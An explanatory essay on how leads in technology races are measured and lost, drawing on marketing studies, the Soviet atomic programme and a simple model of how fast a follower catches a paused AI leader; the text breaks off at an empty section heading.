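# Why leads in technology races erode, gradually or suddenly

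## What a lead is and how its loss is measured

In a technology race, firms, laboratories or states compete to get ahead in a technology and to profit from being ahead. The competitor in front is the leader, and the others are followers. Companies have raced over copying machines and computers, and the United States and China are now racing over artificial intelligence (AI). Leaders usually lose their place eventually, some over decades and others within a few years.

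For their marketing study *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis searched the trade press and company histories of 50 product categories and identified the market pioneer, the first firm to sell the product, in 36 of them. Forty-seven percent of these pioneers had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had ended. Only 11% still led their market. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

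Earlier studies found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, while Golder and Tellis found 10%. Part of the difference is that the earlier data covered only surviving firms and relied on their own descriptions of themselves. In one of the main databases, 52% of firms claimed to be pioneers. People can also overestimate pioneers' success by misremembering a later market leader as the pioneer. In 1967, the magazine *Financial World* used the phrase "pioneer in restaurant franchising" to praise Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's.

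Some leads do last. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983. But few of those brands had been first. Gillette, for example, entered the market for safety razors 27 years after Star. Golder and Tellis found that the firms that led during a market's early growth had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and that more than half of them still led. Many of the brands that stayed in front from 1923 to 1983 sold things like soup and chewing gum. In durable goods, where technology changes more, 67% of pioneers failed, compared with 28% in nondurables.

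Leaders also have less time alone than they once did. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the seller of a new product went without competitors. Across 46 major innovations, the average time fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. This shows only when competitors arrived. A leader can stay ahead long after that, so the size of its lead has to be measured separately.

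### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People commonly measure a lead in three ways and often switch between them without noticing. The capability gap is the difference in performance between leader and follower at one moment, in whatever units suit the technology. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level.

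The time lag has the most careful definition of the three. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) defines it in a comparison of how intensively 185 countries used ten technologies. The paper takes a country's level of use in year *t* and finds the last time, τ, that the United States passed the same level. The lag is *t* − τ. Where τ falls between two American records, the paper interpolates linearly. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years.

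Lags have two practical advantages over gaps. They are measured in years whatever the technology, so one can compare tractors with telephones, and they require a long history only for the leader. But if the United States never reached the other country's level, there is no τ to find, and the supposed leader is really a follower. Comin and colleagues ran into this problem with mobile phones in 2002.

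A hypothetical example shows how much the three measures can differ. Two laboratories start from zero on the same day. The leader gains 10 points a year and the follower 8, each through its own work. After ten years the leader stops, and the follower continues at the same rate.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Time lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 10 points | 1 year | 1.25 years |
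| 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 points | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 11 | 100 | 88 | 12 points | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 12 | 100 | 96 | 4 points | 2.4 years | 0.5 years |

While both laboratories are advancing, all three measures grow. Once the leader stops, the gap and the catch-up time shrink quickly, but the time lag keeps growing. The follower needs a year to cover ground that the leader covered in 0.8 years, so each year it falls another 0.2 years behind the leader's old timetable. Someone who watched only the lag would think the lead was growing until the middle of the thirteenth year, when the follower draws level and the lag drops from two and a half years to zero.

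The example is artificial because the follower keeps a constant speed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development and treats catch-up time as the number of months a leader could halt and still be ahead. In Gan's scenario, which uses assumed numbers rather than estimates, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it has been learning mostly from the leader and has less left to learn. Gan derives a formula for the relation between lag and catch-up time, which shows that a follower that depends on the leader needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests.

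Acceleration also changes how much time a given capability gap represents. On Gan's capability scale, a developer working at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half and about 3 months to cover the second, so a gap of half the scale could represent either amount of work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the American lead over China in November 2026 at 65 points to 47 on one index and, for another pair of models, at six to seven months. Converting the points into months requires knowing how fast each side gains points.

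Real data show the same disagreement. Comin and colleagues found that countries whose income per person was many years behind the American level in 1950 had, on average, cut that lag the most by 2000. Standard studies of economic growth find no such general catching up, because they compare the growth of poor and rich countries during the same years. The lag compares a country with the United States at a similar stage of development, which may have been a century earlier.

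Leads in AI are also hard to measure because developers release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can date the follower's model against the leader's model that scores just above it or just below it, or can fit smooth trend lines to both sides. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) prefers trend lines but concedes that they mask breaks in a trend. That is a serious drawback for anyone looking for sudden change.

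The same analysis puts Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on a combined index of many tests. It also gives a "forward-looking" gap of roughly 8.6 to 11 months before Chinese models match Claude Mythos Preview, an American model. scaling01 counts those months from the American model's launch in April, so this figure is a forecast of the eventual time lag, not of the time left to catch up. Counted from mid-July, the same forecasts leave about five to eight months.

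### What the leader is ahead in

All of this assumes agreement about what to measure. A lead in capability concerns what the technology can do. In AI, measuring it means comparing frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time. A model can drop out of this group without changing, because better ones appear. A lead in inputs concerns the money, talent and equipment that go into making the technology. The input that matters most in the AI literature is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Gan's definition of compute includes chips, data centres and electricity. Leads in sales or military power concern what the leader gets out of the technology.

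These leads can differ greatly in size. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind, while the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their earnings are low partly because most Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This attracts users around the world but makes it hard to charge them.

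Different measures can also show different countries in the lead. A Stanford survey of AI, reported in Fortune (2026), found the United States ahead in the number of top models, 50 to 30, and China ahead in its share of citations to AI research and in industrial robots, of which it installed nearly nine times as many.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that much American anxiety about China comes from treating an advantage in inputs as a lead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators cite this as a reason it will win. Qian replies that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to inputs generally, since a surplus of one is worth little while another is scarce. But even an advantage in the scarce input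 produces a smaller lead than expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* discusses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the sixteenfold American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lag is around half that.

Capability does not automatically become power either. An army that downloads an excellent model still needs compute to run it continuously, and more compute for the experiments that adapt it to logistics or target recognition. The Modern War Institute likewise notes that every organization needs its own infrastructure, even if the model is free.

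The largest lead on this scale is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* explains that the holder could stop everyone else from catching up and shape the future permanently. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed an economic counterpart, in which income from AI pays for further advances until followers can no longer close the gap. Most leads have been much smaller. But people use the word "lead" for both a month's advantage on a mathematics test and permanent dominance, and they often treat one as urgent for reasons that apply to the other.

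### Three ways to lose a lead suddenly

A character in Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926) says he went bankrupt "Gradually and then suddenly" (as quoted by Straight Line Logic). In *Gradually, then suddenly* (2019), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly applied the line to technological change, in which small advances accumulate until the world looks different.

The phrase fits events that need different explanations. Sometimes the gap itself closes quickly. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and, according to Golder and Tellis, dominated the market by 1955. There was hardly any gradual phase, at least in sales, and a careful observer would have had perhaps two years of warning.

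In other cases the follower closes the gap slowly and only the ranking changes abruptly. The follower in the example of the two invented laboratories gains its usual 8 points in the thirteenth year, but in the middle of that year it takes the lead. Rank can't change gradually, so even a steady approach ends in a jump from second place to first. Anyone who tracked the gap could have forecast the date, even though the league table showed no change for twelve years.

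The consequences of losing a lead can also be sudden. Customers, investors and governments may keep treating the old leader as the leader for some time after a follower has passed it, then change their minds together. The old leader then loses orders or influence abruptly, some time after it lost its technical lead, so dating the reversal from sales puts it too late.

A change of rank does not always have consequences. In one scenario in Gan's model, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly keeps working. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but the leader later restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Once in front, the follower has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Whether the leader's months in second place do lasting harm depends on what the follower can do with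 its temporary advantage, which Gan has to assume.

Investors' beliefs about a race can have consequences even when the ranking doesn't change. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that seemed to rival the best American ones, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours estimated that Chinese models were still about six months behind.

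### What closes a lead

A follower can always make progress through its own research, without drawing on the leader's work. But to catch up this way with a leader that is still advancing, it would have to progress faster than the leader, and followers often have less money and fewer people. Most explanations of lost leads therefore involve some process besides the follower's own research.

Diffusion is the spread of the leader's knowledge to followers by any route, such as copying, publication, hiring or theft. In AI, the routes include distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

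Strategic response is a change in effort caused by the lead itself. A follower may spend more because it is behind, or a leader may reduce its effort and profit from its existing position. Golder and Tellis note that this can be the leader's most profitable choice. The response can also protect the lead, as in preemption, where a leader's advantage causes its rivals to give up the race.

A new technology may devalue what the leader knows and owns, making it possible for a follower to leapfrog the leader, or pass it instead of only catching up. The leader's installed base (the customers, equipment and habits already tied to its product) can give it a reason to move slowly. O'Reilly's example is mobile payment, which totaled $13 trillion in China, where credit cards had never taken hold, compared with $50 billion in the United States.

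Finally, a rival may overtake the inventor's country by using a technology across more of its economy. In an interview with the Swiss bank UBS, a writer on general-purpose technologies argues that leadership in AI depends less on having the best experts and most advanced research than on how widely a country uses it. Economists often call this spread of use "diffusion" too, but a country can have full access to a technology and still make little use of it. In 2002, Spain could buy the same personal computers as the United States, though by Comin and colleagues' measure it was 13 years behind in computers per person.

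## How rivals acquire the leader's knowledge

A leader knows that its technology works, how the design fits together, and how to manufacture it reliably at an acceptable cost. Rivals usually learn these in that order, and the last can take them years longer than the first.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research and development executives in 130 American lines of business how firms learn about a competitor's new technology. The executives rated seven methods from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective) for new products and new production processes.

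| Method of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own R&D | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the competitor's R&D staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the competitor's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The top entry, a firm's own R&D, can teach it about rivals because some of that work goes into finding out what a competitor has done. One executive said that such work also helps a firm's research in other areas. Research also prepares a firm to use what it hears. The economist Edwin Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that firms and countries that spend heavily on R&D are quicker to adopt technology from elsewhere.

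Industries vary widely around these averages. In one group of 43 industries, hiring a competitor's researchers was the best way to learn about its processes, with a score of 5.1. In another group of 19, hiring scored 2.4, and only a firm's own R&D and taking products apart scored 4 or more.

### Learning that it can be done

Rivals quickly learn what a leader has decided to build. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once the innovation existed, they generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

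A rival that knows only that the leader has decided to pursue a technology learns what to aim for and that a well-informed competitor thinks the target is worth the money, but not how to reach it. The rival's engineers can still cite the leader's decision when they ask for a budget. A finished product is better evidence because it shows that the technology is possible, so rivals can stop spending money to find out.

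### Publications, patents and licences

Scientists publish to get credit for being first, so many of their results reach rivals openly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long this takes. Scientific work typically took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, compared with 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. Scientific work took about three years to pass between universities, or between universities and firms. These figures overstate how long it takes to learn something, because a citation appears only after the reader has done and published further research.

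A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention. Rivals can therefore learn from the patent even as it restrains them, and in most industries the restraint is weak. Executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought the main limitation of patents was that competitors can legally "invent around" them. Among the 18 industries with the most respondents, drugs was the only one in which a majority rated product patents above every other way of protecting an advantage. A court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but it is much harder to decide whether two complicated machines do the same work in substantially the same way. Some firms don't patent their new processes, to avoid disclosing how they work.

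A leader that licenses its technology decides what to pass on and to whom. Semiconductor firms need one another's patents and license them widely, but the established firms rarely license a newcomer until it has a significant position in the market. Knowledge can therefore spread easily among the leading firms while outsiders get little of it. Governments sometimes intervene to help the outsiders, and some developing countries have required American companies to license their technology to a local firm before they could sell there.

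### Products, suppliers and customers

A firm can close its factory to visitors, but it has to sell its products, and any competitor can buy one. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart to work out its design. Distillation is a rough equivalent for AI models, whose outputs any customer can collect. A competitor can see a finished product's parts and how they fit together, but can learn little from it about the conditions in the factory or the designs that failed, which is why the executives rated reverse engineering much higher for products than for processes. Some electronics makers encase their circuits in epoxy resin to make them hard to examine.

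Secrecy may encourage reverse engineering. Research described by Purdue University in 2026 found that firms relying heavily on trade secrets prompted more reverse engineering by their rivals. The proposed explanation is that rivals who can't learn from publications, patents or partnerships study the product instead. Another possibility is that the firms with the most secrets have the most worth copying.

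A follower can get the leader's performance from suppliers without learning what the leader knows. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a witness attributed China's better weapons mainly to improvements in its own manufacturing and to foreign components and technology acquired through trade and espionage. The witness thought Chinese applied research was not yet good enough to build modern weapons, except in a few areas such as missiles. A country in that position can narrow the capability gap by buying parts, but it still depends on the seller.

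### People

Much of what engineers know is never written down. Some of it is too specialized for anyone to bother publishing. Some is tacit knowledge, skills people learn by doing a job and can't fully put into words, such as sensing when a process is about to go wrong.

von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, describes how engineers at competing steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, traded unpublished know-how with one another. An engineer with a problem could spend months solving it or could ask someone who had probably solved it already, and that person often worked for a competitor. The trade depends on returning favors, so an engineer from a firm far behind, with little to offer, should expect fewer answers.

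Rivals can hire the leader's employees to gain skills that can't be taught through conversation. But one recruit rarely knows every part of a complicated technology, and the old employer keeps the equipment and the rest of the team.

### The cost and speed of copying

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner first measured the cost of imitation in a study published in 1981. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. The costs included everything from applied research to the factory and the start of marketing. Mansfield reports that, on average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

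Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had experience with related products, which its patents didn't disclose and rivals couldn't easily get.

Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have disclosed what the innovator was keeping secret.

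Levin and colleagues found similar results in a much larger survey. In most industries, respondents estimated that duplicating a major new product without a patent would cost between half and all of what the innovator spent on R&D, and in 89 of 129 industries they estimated it would take one to three years. For a patented product, respondents in 57 of the 129 industries said that duplication would take more than three years or that nobody could do it in time to matter.

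A rough calculation combines the two Mansfield studies. Suppose an innovator needs five years to bring a product to market. A typical imitator would then need three and a half. An imitator that starts work when it hears of the decision, 15 months in, would finish three months before the innovator. One that waits for the details, and gets them a year after the launch, would finish four and a half years behind.

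Agarwal and Gort's more recent average of 3.4 years before competitors appeared is much closer to the second figure. This suggests that imitators usually needed more than the news that someone else was trying. The comparison is only suggestive, because imitators may also have waited to see whether the product would sell, and because the three studies cover different products.

Competitors appeared much sooner in later decades than at the start of the twentieth century. One likely reason is that companies began moving technology between countries much faster. According to Mansfield, about 27% of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978.

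The trend may have since reversed. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that knowledge now passes more slowly from leading American firms to the rest than it did around 1980. Their evidence is indirect. They looked at changes such as rising market concentration and the declining entry of new firms, and slower diffusion best explained the whole pattern in their model of the economy.

### The American atomic monopoly

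In August 1945 the United States' lead in atomic weapons looked unusually secure. Grace (2020) searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps and found ten events, including the atomic bomb, that each produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

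Forecasts of how long the American atomic monopoly would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the American government's wartime science, warned in September 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The president of Du Pont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years just to build a similar one. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said the monopoly could last as long as twenty years. He doubted that Soviet industry could do the work, and he had helped the United States and Britain buy up most of the high-grade uranium ore then known.

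The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union a great deal in building its first atomic bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium weapon. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested successfully in 1951, but Lavrenty Beria, the security chief in charge of the programme, wanted the American design because it had already worked.

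Some of the information that helped the Soviet Union was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how the Manhattan Project had produced its uranium and plutonium. The report left out the engineering details but showed which approaches had succeeded. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that the weapon worked, and two weeks after the bombing Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build one.

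The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Its programme had to find and mine uranium, make graphite pure enough for a reactor, and build both a large production reactor in the Urals and a chemical plant to extract plutonium from the intensely radioactive fuel. At first it relied on uranium that Soviet teams had taken from Germany, and prisoners did much of the construction. The production reactor started up in 1948 and soon needed major repairs.

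The historian David Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which would mean they saved it two or three years. That is a lot of time, but Soviet engineers still had to do most of the work. The Soviet bomb took four years from Stalin's decision in August 1945, while the American one took about three from the summer of 1942, so this is a case in which imitation took longer than innovation. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet engineers, because the war had wrecked their country.

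The test still surprised Washington. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated the estimate in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. The agency's forecast was worse than the one Bush and Conant had made five years earlier.

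American analysts had almost no sources inside the Soviet programme. They reasoned largely from the supply of uranium, which they underestimated, and they didn't yet know what Fuchs had given away. Bush and Conant had reasoned more generally that the physics was no secret and other countries had good physicists too. The Soviet Union had been closing the gap for four years in places that outsiders couldn't see, so the end of the monopoly looked far more abrupt to the Americans than to the Soviets.

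### Tacit knowledge and modern weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that rising countries can no longer catch up cheaply in advanced weapons by using research that richer countries have paid for. Scholars of international relations often assume that rising countries have this "advantage of backwardness". Globalization and better communications do spread knowledge, but the weapons have become so complex that their performance is harder to reproduce than it used to be.

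The British battleship Dreadnought entered service in 1906 and made older battleships obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later, in 1909, although it lacked the steam turbines that made Dreadnought fast. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed twelve years later, in 2017, at first with Russian engines. China also had opportunities that Imperial Germany lacked, including the ability to steal digital files from the other side of the world.

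Modern weapons are hard to copy partly because they tolerate so little error. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli write that extremely small imperfections can make a whole system fail or leave an aircraft exposed to enemy countermeasures. Designers find these flaws through years of testing. A stolen blueprint may show the final shape of a part, but not why it has that shape or what went wrong with previous versions. That knowledge is spread across the members of a large organization, so no single defector could take all of it to a rival.

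Even if China stole all of America's research and development, it would still have to rebuild much of the experience behind the research. This makes some warnings about cyber-espionage less alarming, including the security analyst Richard Clarke's fear, which Gilli and Gilli recount in The Washington Post, that China could steal it all.

The argument has met resistance. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated it in *Correspondence* (2019), in the same journal that published it. Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military affairs, objected that China trails the United States in stealth technology but is ahead of everyone else, as Gilli and Gilli report in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). A country can benefit a great deal from imitation without catching up with the leader, and the comparison with the F-22 may not matter much to China's neighbors.

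Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, with excellent steelmakers and shipyards, while China began work on stealth fighters from a much weaker position. China's longer delay could therefore reflect its industrial weakness as much as the complexity of the technology, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. If industrial weakness was the cause, the delay should shrink as Chinese industry improves. According to the 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, manufacturing was already no longer the obstacle.

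Gilli and Gilli are probably right about stealth fighters, but their conclusion doesn't extend to every advanced technology. The atomic bomb also required an enormous and unfamiliar industrial effort, and the Soviet Union managed it in four years. This was possible partly because a first bomb only has to explode, whereas a fighter has to beat other fighters that their designers keep improving, so a nearly perfect copy may be worth little.

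In all of these cases, facts spread much faster than skills. Rivals learn within a year or two that something is possible, roughly how it works, and whatever they can see by buying it. They are much slower to learn how to manufacture it or make thousands of parts work together, and even with a complete set of documents they still need factories and materials. The executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated secrecy as more effective for processes than for products, which fits this pattern, but they rated lead time, the advantage of being earlier, higher for both. By the time a competitor has worked out the details of a product, those details are a year or more old, and a leader that has kept working will have something better.

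## How fast a gap closes, in a simple model

A leader that keeps working stays ahead of rivals who are still learning its older methods, but it is less clear what happens when the leader slows down or stops. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". If "lead" means the time lag, a country six months ahead could pause for only six months. Gan's model explains why it could pause for longer, and how much longer.

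In the simplest version of Gan's model, the leader's capability rises by *v* units a month. The follower gains *a* units a month from its own research. It also gains a fixed share *d* of the capability gap *G* each month through diffusion. The leader's progress widens the gap and the follower's progress narrows it, so

change in *G* per month = *v* − *a* − *dG*

Suppose the leader gains 1 unit a month and is 6 units ahead. The follower gains 0.20 units a month from its own research and 0.80 from diffusion, which makes *d* about 0.133. Both sides then gain 1 unit a month, so the gap stays at 6. The leader covered those 6 units in the last six months, so the time lag is six months.

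The gap stops changing at (*v* − *a*)/*d*, which here is 0.80/0.133, or 6 units, and it returns there if something disturbs it. The follower needs 0.80 units a month from diffusion to keep pace with the leader. At a gap of 8 units it would get 1.07 and gain on the leader, while at 4 units it would get only 0.53 and fall back. If the leader doubled its speed, the follower would eventually double its speed too, but it would be 13.5 units behind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese AI companies to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

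### When the leader halts

If the leader stops, *v* is zero and the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* each month. It shrinks by 1 unit a month at first, then more slowly as the gap narrows.

| Months after the halt | Capability gap | Follower's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

In this model, with the leader halted, the follower closes the first half of the gap in 3.8 months and the second half in another 8.2. It slows down because it has less left to copy as it gets closer, until it depends almost entirely on its own slow research. Someone who projected the first month's progress forward would expect the follower to catch up in about half the time it actually takes.

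The exact catch-up time is ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This follows because *G* + *a*/*d* shrinks by the same proportion every month after a halt. In the example, the catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months, which is twice the time lag.

The ratio of catch-up time to time lag depends only on how much the follower relies on diffusion. Let *u* stand for *dG*/*a*, the follower's gain from diffusion divided by its gain from its own research. For a follower that was keeping pace before the halt, the ratio is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. With no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a six-month lag allows only a six-month pause. In the example *u* is 4 and the ratio is 2. The ratio reaches 3 when diffusion contributes about 16 times as much as the follower's own research.

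A follower that did no research of its own would halve the gap every 5.2 months but never fully close it. To pass a leader that is still advancing, a follower has to do its own research faster than the leader does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reaches a similar conclusion about laboratories with little compute. They can find better algorithms and data themselves, replicate the leaders' innovations, or train on the leaders' models, but only the first could take them past the frontier. Catching up might still make it easier to leapfrog the leader later.

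Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned ByteDance's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, and a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the original. The ban was reportedly also meant to avoid angering the White House.

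### When the leader slows down

If the leader in the example slows to half its old speed, it still keeps a lead indefinitely. The resting gap falls to (0.50 − 0.20)/0.133, or 2.25 units, and the actual gap approaches that value over a couple of years.

| Months at half speed | Capability gap | Time lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
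| 12 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

After a year the gap has halved, but the time lag is still six months because the leader now takes twice as long to cover each unit. If the leader had to stop completely at that point, the follower would need almost four months less to catch up than at the start.

At a tenth of its old speed, the leader gains 0.10 units a month, less than the 0.20 the follower gains from its own research. The resting gap is then negative, so the follower passes the leader after about 16 months. The leader stays in front only if it gains at least 0.20 units a month. At exactly that speed, the follower keeps getting closer but never catches up. After two years the leader is 0.24 units ahead and could halt for only about a month before the follower caught up.

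Gan finds the same thing in a fuller version of the model, where progress depends on compute. At full speed, the leader devotes half its compute to improving its models. It could cut this to less than 1% and still finish ahead, but the follower would then be right behind it. A government that promises only to "keep the lead" could therefore do so and still have no time to react to anything.

### What would make the loss abrupt

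As long as *v*, *a* and *d* stay fixed, the gap follows a smooth curve and only the ranking changes abruptly. A lead can disappear suddenly only if something changes the gap directly or changes one of the speeds.

If the follower steals everything the leader has, the gap drops from 6 units to zero in a day. But a leader that keeps working soon pulls away again, because the follower has nothing left to copy and slows to 0.20 units a month. The gap would be 3.3 units after six months and 4.8 after a year. The theft has a lasting effect on the gap if the leader has halted, or if what the follower stole speeds up its own research, as an AI model that can do research might.

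Stealing half of the gap from a halted leader saves the follower 3.8 months, less than half of its 12, because it could have copied that half quickly anyway.

Theft also makes it harder to tell whether slowing down shortens a lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. If they race to build highly capable systems, China might have the same systems soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could give the companies a larger lead when it matters most.

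A jump in the follower's own research is harder to see. If *a* doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, the gap is still 6 units at first, but the catch-up time immediately falls from 12 months to 8.2. If *a* jumps to 1.20, the follower passes the leader in 12 months even if the leader keeps moving at full speed. With *a* at 0.20, the follower would need the same time to catch a halted leader. The gap depends only on the difference between *v* and *a*, so a breakthrough by the follower has the same effect as a failure by the leader. In Gan's model, the old leader learns nothing from the new one after being passed. That seems too pessimistic, since the old leader would have every reason to start copying.

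A leader can also stall without choosing to, because a method stops working or money runs out. The gap then closes just as it would in a deliberate halt, fastest in the first month. If the leader takes three months to admit that it has stalled, it will have lost more than 40% of its lead by then.

### Gan's numbers

Gan sets the fuller model to match a time lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures come from AI Futures Project, which judged, in a scenario, that the American lead over China was about four to eight months and that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody can measure the catch-up time while the leader keeps advancing, but measurements give some support to the lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

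With those inputs, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Gan calculated the 81% as the share that would make the two judgements consistent, so it isn't evidence of how much China copies. The share is also sensitive to those judgements. If the catch-up time is 12 months, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

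Gan also varies how much the follower depends on diffusion, while keeping it six months behind. The last two columns show how long the follower takes to catch up if it starts work at the beginning of a pause by both sides, or two years into the pause.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after two years (months) |
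|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 0%, equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The first row may make the follower too weak. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower in that row does as much research as it could with about a sixtieth (1.7%) of the leader's compute. The sixteenfold American compute advantage discussed in ChinaTalk would leave the follower with a quarter of the leader's research speed, close to the second row. If the rest of the model is right, the United States could then halt for about nine months, which is still longer than the lag.

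The catch-up times in the last column are much shorter because Gan assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months. If both countries stop improving their models, the gap doesn't change. But a follower that secretly resumes work has more compute than it had when the pause began. In the baseline, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and 5.7 after a two-year pause.

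The simple formula reproduces most of this. Under Gan's assumptions, research speed doubles every year, so in the example *a* would rise from 0.20 to 0.40 and then 0.80. The catch-up time would fall to 8.2 months and then 5.2, while the leader stayed 6 units ahead.

A paused leader accumulates compute too. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a laboratory that resumes after a pause passes each later level of capability faster than it would have without one. With Gan's numbers, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month programme delays the finish by only about five months. This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate when they can't use them to build better models, which their investors might not accept. AI Futures Project warns that the unused compute could make progress extremely fast once an agreement to limit development ended.

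### If diffusion works differently

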